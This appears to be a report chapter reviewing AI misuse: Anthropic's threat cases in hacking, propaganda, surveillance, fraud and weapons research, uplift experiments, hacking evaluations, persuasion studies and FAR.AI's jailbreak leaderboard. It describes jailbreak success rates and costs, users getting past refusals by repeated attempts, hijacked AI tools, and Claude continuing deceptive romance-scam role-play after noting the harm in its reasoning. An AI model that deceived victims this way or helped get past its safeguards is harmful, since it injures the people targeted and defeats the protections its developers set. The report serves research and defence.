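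No single government or company could have stopped all of this. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but the hotel suppliers had to secure their own systems, and the victims had to find out what they had lost. Microsoft had already published its own account of the hotel attacks in July 2026, so Anthropic's logs are not the only evidence for them. The link to the Russian state is less certain, because Anthropic describes its attribution only as consistent with public reporting.

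People still chose the targets and adjusted the instructions, but Claude was used in every stage from research to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It is hard to judge how much this added, because Russian intelligence stole diplomats' email long before it had large models. The clearest gain was speed. Anthropic argues that automatically rebuilding malware shifts the burden onto defenders, who used to slow attackers down with each new detection. It says attackers can outrun defenders this way "at least in theory", but gives no figure for how long the rebuilt malware went undetected.

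### Criminals, students and an activist

Several non-state actors ran operations of a similar size. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

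A Chinese-speaking group that probably worked from Changsha had agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic identified the students as two of several operators. The group probed foreign governments as well as Chinese companies. Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions were all in China, but also reports that it retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The victims included Chinese organisations, although the group was itself probably based in China and used an American model.

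In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used AI to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. One stolen dataset contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The whole campaign used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist paid for none of the AI.

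Anthropic concludes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible for the activist, whose platform combined tens of millions of rows of leaked data, but it is an investigator's judgement made without a comparison group. Criminal gangs carried out large data thefts before they had AI agents, and one stolen password for a shared supplier can expose hundreds of companies whether or not AI copies the data.

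### Propaganda, surveillance and fraud

Anthropic's nine influence cases show that audience size depends little on the volume of writing. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It took different political sides in different countries, apparently to suit paying clients. Most of the articles drew hardly any readers. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic did better because it had a radio station, Lengo Songo, that broadcast its material every day. The person running the operation also had Claude write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

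Companies grade such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic graded eight of its nine cases, of which the radio operation reached Category Four and the rest stayed at Three or below. Anthropic did not grade the ninth case, four users who wrote for Russian state media and whose work was released through outlets that already had an audience. One post that Anthropic traced had about 2,000 views, but at least one other text was broadcast.

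The surveillance cases involve governments watching people at home and abroad. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to design a system for the state intelligence service that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Banning the account stopped further design work, but the finished system kept running because it uses models on local computers.

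In Syria, the person recruiting informants against Uyghur fighters spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in and coached the recruiter throughout the conversations. It refused some requests, such as help with covert interrogation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The list of targets supports his claim, since governments were already watching Tibetans, Falun Gong members, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian exiles.

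The fraud case best shows the scale of misuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI characters, although it advertised all of them as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, some 4,700 characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 each. American users paid to keep chatting. The studio hired real people for the video calls that Claude could not make. Anthropic's safeguards did poorly because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Claude stayed in character even in some conversations where it had noted the harm in its reasoning and the victim had mentioned serious illness or distress. Anthropic did not estimate how much money the victims lost.

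### Biological research and conventional weapons

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. A military research institute was to host the work. Klein told The New York Times that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the result into a weapon, but found the combination worrying. The project continued, and after the reseller platform's operator regained access, Claude helped edit the project's research documents.

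The filters had a clearer effect in the case of a scientist who spent weeks planning research into how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters did not block the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

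Anthropic does not take these cases as a sign of an imminent biological threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are not evidence of a weapons programme or that Claude helped one succeed.

The purpose is clearer in the conventional weapons cases. A cell in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km and a further set of missiles. It used Claude to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the cell's engineers asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time they were banned, they had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

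A small freelance team in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. A Chinese researcher with apparent links to the Academy of Military Sciences had Claude build software for planning attacks on air defences, then changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found no sign that the Yemeni cell had put a working weapon into service. The Russian swarm had run only in simulation, though some of its code had been loaded onto real circuit boards.

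### What other companies have found

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports, based partly on different evidence. OpenAI, like Anthropic, mainly studies its own users. Google adds what its Mandiant unit learns from investigating break-ins for victims. Microsoft sees many attacks on its customers, because it screens email and protects computers for a vast number of them. Agreement among these companies is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if they all relied on chatbot logs.

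They agree that most attackers add AI to what they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a hacker and a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to do their existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that malicious users combine models with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes switch between several models in one operation. The dating studio also used several models, with Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. If one developer bans such a user, the operation may lose only a model it can replace.

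Google's descriptions have become more dramatic over time. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February 2026 edition again stressed productivity, in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The May 2026 edition described an "industrial-scale" use of models, a phrase that refers to how attackers organise their work, not to the number of attacks.

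In the same month Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. If Google is right, AI had already helped a real attacker with one of the harder tasks in hacking. The case of Anthropic's Changsha group also suggests this, since the group used its own laboratory to confirm several unknown flaws.

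Common attack methods have changed much less. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reported that criminals were already using AI to write malware faster and make fake content more realistic. Microsoft (2026) expected AI to make attacks faster, larger and more autonomous, but found that attackers still relied heavily on phishing and impersonation to get in. Familiar techniques also dominate in Anthropic's cases and the British government's incident data.

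Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at technology companies. Their wages were meant to fund weapons programmes, and they seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude. Data Privacy and Security Insider summarises a Microsoft report from March 2026 that includes North Koreans among the attackers who use AI throughout their operations.

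The same 2025 report from Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations in about a month, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The ShinyHunters affiliates reached far more organisations in 2026, but through suppliers that hold many companies' data. Comparing the two cases therefore does not show how fast AI-assisted crime is growing.

Both big American chatbot companies have recorded scammers using their models. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the accounts OpenAI banned in August 2026 belonged to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who wanted their messages to be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

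The companies' findings on propaganda differ more. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian users who secretly ran a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI placed the campaign in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). No campaign in Anthropic's report was rated as high. AI-written text does not seem to be the reason for the rating. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

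OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also describes an Iranian campaign that relied more on the model. Its operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors under the names of invented journalists. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). Like the radio station in Bangui, both campaigns reached their audiences through institutions that people already trusted or could mistake for genuine ones.

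Outsiders have checked parts of some cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how Russian users used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had ever heard of the institute. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

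The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two campaigns, one of which spread the claim that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI, which depends on those data centres, acknowledges that the debate is legitimate. Accounts that probably came from China may well have tried to exploit it, but that does not show whether the complaint about bills is true. Developers also look more responsible when they catch misuse, and Google and Microsoft sell protection against it. Because the companies exchange warnings, two reports about the same group may come from a single discovery.

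### How much misuse there is, and how much AI adds

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse exists. The records leave little doubt that people have used AI models for hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud, and that these users range from state services to a single activist. They also show that the user, the model and the victim are often in three different countries. The biological cases do not prove misuse, because nobody has established that the scientists meant harm.

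To estimate the total amount of misuse, researchers would need to know how many accounts each company examined, how many misusers it missed and how many people used models that nobody monitors. Police and government figures do not provide a total either. The NCSC's counts, for example, do not list AI-assisted incidents separately, and the number of nationally significant incidents in Britain fell in a year when developers were reporting more serious misuse. Both can be true if AI mostly replaced work that hackers used to do by hand, or if many AI-assisted attacks were too small to count as nationally significant.

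What would have happened without AI is clearer in some cases than in others. The recruiter in Syria knew no Arabic, and the North Korean workers apparently could not do their jobs unaided, so the model supplied a skill they lacked. Even then, a translator or a better-trained colleague might have filled in, at greater expense and with more risk of exposure. The Russian spies and the Chinese arms researcher already had the skills they needed, and AI probably saved them time.

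An organisation's use of AI can also expose it to attack. One Russian-speaking criminal manipulated an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its access keys, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic reports that the criminal was seeking an unreleased Claude model and never got it. Microsoft warns that attackers can use an organisation's own AI systems for malicious purposes.

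The role of AI is disputed in one of the largest recent thefts. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as the news site The Record reported in November. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered the same month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

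Given Segal's argument, it is misleading to count the whole $6.3 billion as damage done by AI, since nobody has shown that the thieves would have failed without the tool. But hijacking the tool was still part of the attack. A chatbot company's refusal training and account bans are designed to stop criminals who ask for help. They protect much less against criminals who take over a tool that a legitimate customer has already connected to its own systems. In such cases, prevention depends heavily on what the customer allows the tool to do.

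## Experiments on how much models help attackers

Experiments can estimate how much a model helps attackers by comparing people who use one with people who don't. Case records don't allow this comparison because they can't show what the same hackers or propagandists would have managed without AI. Researchers randomly assign participants to work either with a model or with only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and give everyone the same task. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and effort, so if one group does much better, the model is the likely reason. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these experiments human uplift studies and report that they increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating models.

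A cheaper method is to test the model alone on a fixed set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay from the AI evaluation group METR (2026). That result shows how much the model knows, but not whether a beginner would think of the right question, notice a wrong answer or successfully follow a correct one. This limitation matters less when a model can do the whole job itself. An agent can carry out most of a computer intrusion, so testing the agent alone comes close to testing the attack, but laboratory work still needs a person.

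The result also depends on what the model is compared with, as it did for the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. That comparison can show how much AI in general has raised the danger, but not how much one more model adds.

### Biology on paper

In 2024, OpenAI and the American research organisation RAND each tested whether models helped people plan biological attacks, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Experiments with the much better models of 2025 gave a different result.

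Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with models got a little over 17% right, and people with only the internet got about 5%. The study's best-known figure, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), compares the two groups' odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The percentage of right answers was a little over three times as high with models.

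Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A bigger weakness is that only ten people, none with a science background, did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, so the questions they answered with help were not randomly assigned.

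On one benchmark the models made no difference. Participants without a model scored 0.58, and those with one scored 0.53. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants with a text to read instead of literature to search for. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have been in finding the right material. But this explanation is uncertain because the team had also accidentally left out part of the benchmark's instructions.

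### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions. Both groups had the internet, but one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other had all AI tools blocked. The tasks stood in for parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the participants received no technical training except in safety. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

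Too few participants succeeded for the trial to settle much. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models either lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore weak evidence that models do not help at all.

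More sensitive measures suggest that models helped somewhat. People with models did better than the internet group at 21 of 22 monitored steps. They gained most in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. This analysis was not preplanned, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes a fivefold gain very unlikely for novices using the models of that time.

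Both studies used the same generation of models, so better AI cannot explain why the effect was large on written questions and small in the laboratory. Part of the reason is that experts write benchmark questions using technical terms and supply the relevant facts, while a beginner in a laboratory has to work out what has gone wrong and then describe it. Hong's participants often received wrong recommendations about materials, and novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such mistakes. Manual skill also explains part of the difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models lost confidence in them, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

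Poor use of the models probably mattered too. Four in ten people who had access to them never uploaded a picture of their work. Even in Zhang's written tasks, models alone often did better than novices who used them. On one molecular biology benchmark, models alone scored 0.49, while novices using them scored 0.25. Uplift could therefore rise simply because people get better at using AI.

### Determined attackers and missing safeguards

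A determined attacker might practise for longer than the paid students in the trial, or recruit a trained biologist. But the attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory in secret, and the trial left out both steps. Stronger motivation would also help people without AI, so it does not by itself make the uplift larger. METR's essay, whose author helped run the laboratory trial, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

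Trained biologists may be the more worrying group, and the evidence on them is thin. Anthropic had people with biology doctorates spend up to 16 hours writing a plan for recreating a virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, made 4.3 errors on average. They did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. None of them produced a complete plan. However, the model alone scored 0.57 on a virology benchmark on which experts average 0.22.

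Results from groups this small are rough. In the same series of trials, people who used Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people who used its successor, Opus 4.6 (5.6 against 6.6), perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. There are also few such trials to compare. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but did not think the model had reached the higher danger level the company associates with new kinds of weapon. The company called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

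Testers often remove safeguards on purpose. Hong's participants and Anthropic's biologists used models without safety filters, so these results describe what someone could get from a model after defeating its protections. A customer of a well-guarded service would get less, but how much less is hard to say. Zhang's participants used models with safeguards, and 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely work, but many of the questions also have legitimate uses, so answering them was not always a failure of the safeguards.

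In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future study found that AI models increased laboratory skill fivefold. They expected the risk to rise less than the skill, presumably because other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and keeping the work secret, would remain.

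Good trials are also slow. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR's essay proposes repeating such trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests. A result that arrives a few months late is useful if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards, but it may come too late for an open-weight model.

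### Hacking, with people and without them

RAND's trial of whether AI helps people hack went out of date within months. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial, and 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half the participants models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and set everyone three simulated attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant.

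Novices gained most at the beginning, when the models seem to have given them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The refusals slowed them down, which helps defenders somewhat, but those who kept trying often got past them.

In June 2026 the same team reported giving the challenges to an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, with two newer models that anyone could buy (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas the people in the earlier trial had had eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. Writing the agent's instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

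This second test had no control group, but one was hardly necessary because people without AI had almost always failed at the harder challenges. However, a model sometimes built on progress that another model had made on the target system. Even so, the two studies show that old trials can badly underestimate current uplift, especially when a new kind of tool removes the need for a skilled user.

The AI Security Institute has tested stronger models on longer attacks. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus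 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the takeover.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the takeover in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also solved a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is firmer evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before.

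In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or growing a little less than threefold per year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

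### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To use a new software flaw, a hacker has to find it and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, reaches different conclusions about these two abilities.

There is strong evidence of a jump in models' ability to develop exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

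Progress in finding flaws is harder to measure. In April 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Such figures therefore don't prove a leap in ability, although many people took them as proof. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

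The test on curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than its predecessors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers, but the model found no new kinds of flaw in Firefox. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in searching probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, which could still matter a great deal to a small team with thousands of reports to check.

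Not every customer gets the hacking capabilities measured in these tests. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has filters that send hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 as a result. The tested models are also no longer the most capable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests.

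### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Most hacking tests measure only what an attacker could gain. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index focuses on defence. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

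Defenders have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and many defenders can search at the same time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in less than three weeks.

But a fix protects only those who install it. Many organisations install updates slowly, and a published update can show attackers where the flaw was. If a hospital takes 30 days to install an update and an attacker needs 20 days to write an exploit, the hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. For this reason, Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would greatly increase successful attacks unless organisations install updates much faster.

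A month after the launch of Mythos Preview, security professionals were fairly calm, and some considered the wider reaction overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results depended on how well people directed the models and checked their output. Both articles appeared while access was restricted, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if criminals had the same tools.

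That restriction may not hold for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. Large software makers with good engineers may become safer, while organisations that run old, unpatched systems will probably face attackers who no longer need much skill. Sperisen and colleagues think that novices can already exploit many such systems or will be able to very soon.

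### Persuasion

Models are very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

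The models' main advantage seems to be the amount of information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

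*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the change in people's opinions after talking with a model remained a month later. Conversations were also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, so a propagandist who fills websites with AI-written articles is using the less persuasive method. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation also made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, although the researchers caution that it may be hard to get people to engage in this way outside a paid survey.

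In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. A single open conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller effect could easily be zero.

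The gap is due in large part to how rarely the subject came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the stealth group never saw it mentioned. If the hidden arguments affected only the other 60%, their effect on those people was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Brief remarks must therefore also be much less persuasive than a full discussion.

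The experiment covered one issue on which few Americans have firm views, and it tested a chatbot whose owner secretly steers it. A propagandist who instead messages people on social media must also get them to read and reply, which the influence campaigns exposed by AI companies mostly failed to do.

### Fraud

Fraudsters have less trouble keeping a conversation going, because victims believe they are talking to a friend, a lover or a colleague. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for a week. They thought both were human, but one was a model. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample is tiny, and the experiment covered only the early stages of a romance scam, in which the fraudster finds a victim and builds trust. It cannot show that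 a model would be better than a person at getting victims to hand over their savings.

Most of the work is in the early stages, though. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam industry insiders, many of them survivors of human trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 workers, 87% of the staff only found victims and gained their trust. A gang could replace much of that labour with models even if experienced criminals still had to take the money.

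Phishing emails are easier to test because researchers can count clicks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written by itself. Messages from human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. AI would therefore more than quadruple the click rate for a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary messages. A criminal who already employs experts would get few or no extra clicks but would save time and wages.

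In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, and even slightly less suspicious than harmless ones. The real phishing emails came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of phishing, so someone had probably already recognised many of them as fraud. That would make the AI-written emails look better by comparison. Survey ratings are also weaker evidence than clicks.

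Filters are bad at catching romance scams, as they were with the dating apps that used Claude. Gressel and colleagues ran scam conversations through three widely used filters, including one from OpenAI, and none flagged any conversation.

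## Comparisons of safeguards across developers and open-weight models

Attackers can choose which model to use, so the weakest safeguards on a capable model can matter more than the average ones. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried the same jailbreaks on the leading models of four American companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports many reliable jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

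### FAR.AI's test of four models

Timm and colleagues combined 67 jailbreak methods, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random and designed the other 500 with expert guidance. The attacks carried harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Attacks that did well on a few requests went on to a final test of 72 requests per area. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it gets detailed, usable help with at least 75% of the requests in an area, or 54 of 72. This threshold separates methods an attacker could reuse from one-off successes.

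| Model and developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

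Expertise helped even more than these counts show, because there were only half as many expert-guided attacks as random ones. About 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%.

The average cost is what FAR.AI paid to query the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, and excludes the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues also made a stricter estimate that discounts near-identical jailbreaks and adds the cost of checking that a jailbreak works reliably. On that estimate, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. A single figure can mislead because the result depends on the method. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI highlights a cost of only $24 for cyberattacks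 with Grok 4.5, but on the stricter estimate cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team tried.

The random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. This suggests that developers guard this area best, but the automated grader may have missed some universal jailbreaks. In a sample that people checked, it missed a third of the successful biology answers. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The grader does not miss all of them, since ten expert-guided attacks passed the threshold on the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 stopped all ten, but in the other four areas it was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

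Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks despite their zeros, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. A month earlier, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) had concluded that sustained automated testing could still reliably break even the best models. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 also dates from June, though Anthropic has since addressed it, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

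Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were correct, so their results show how often safeguards failed but give little indication of how much harm the answers could do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale that would grade the severity of jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how wide a range of tasks they cover and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

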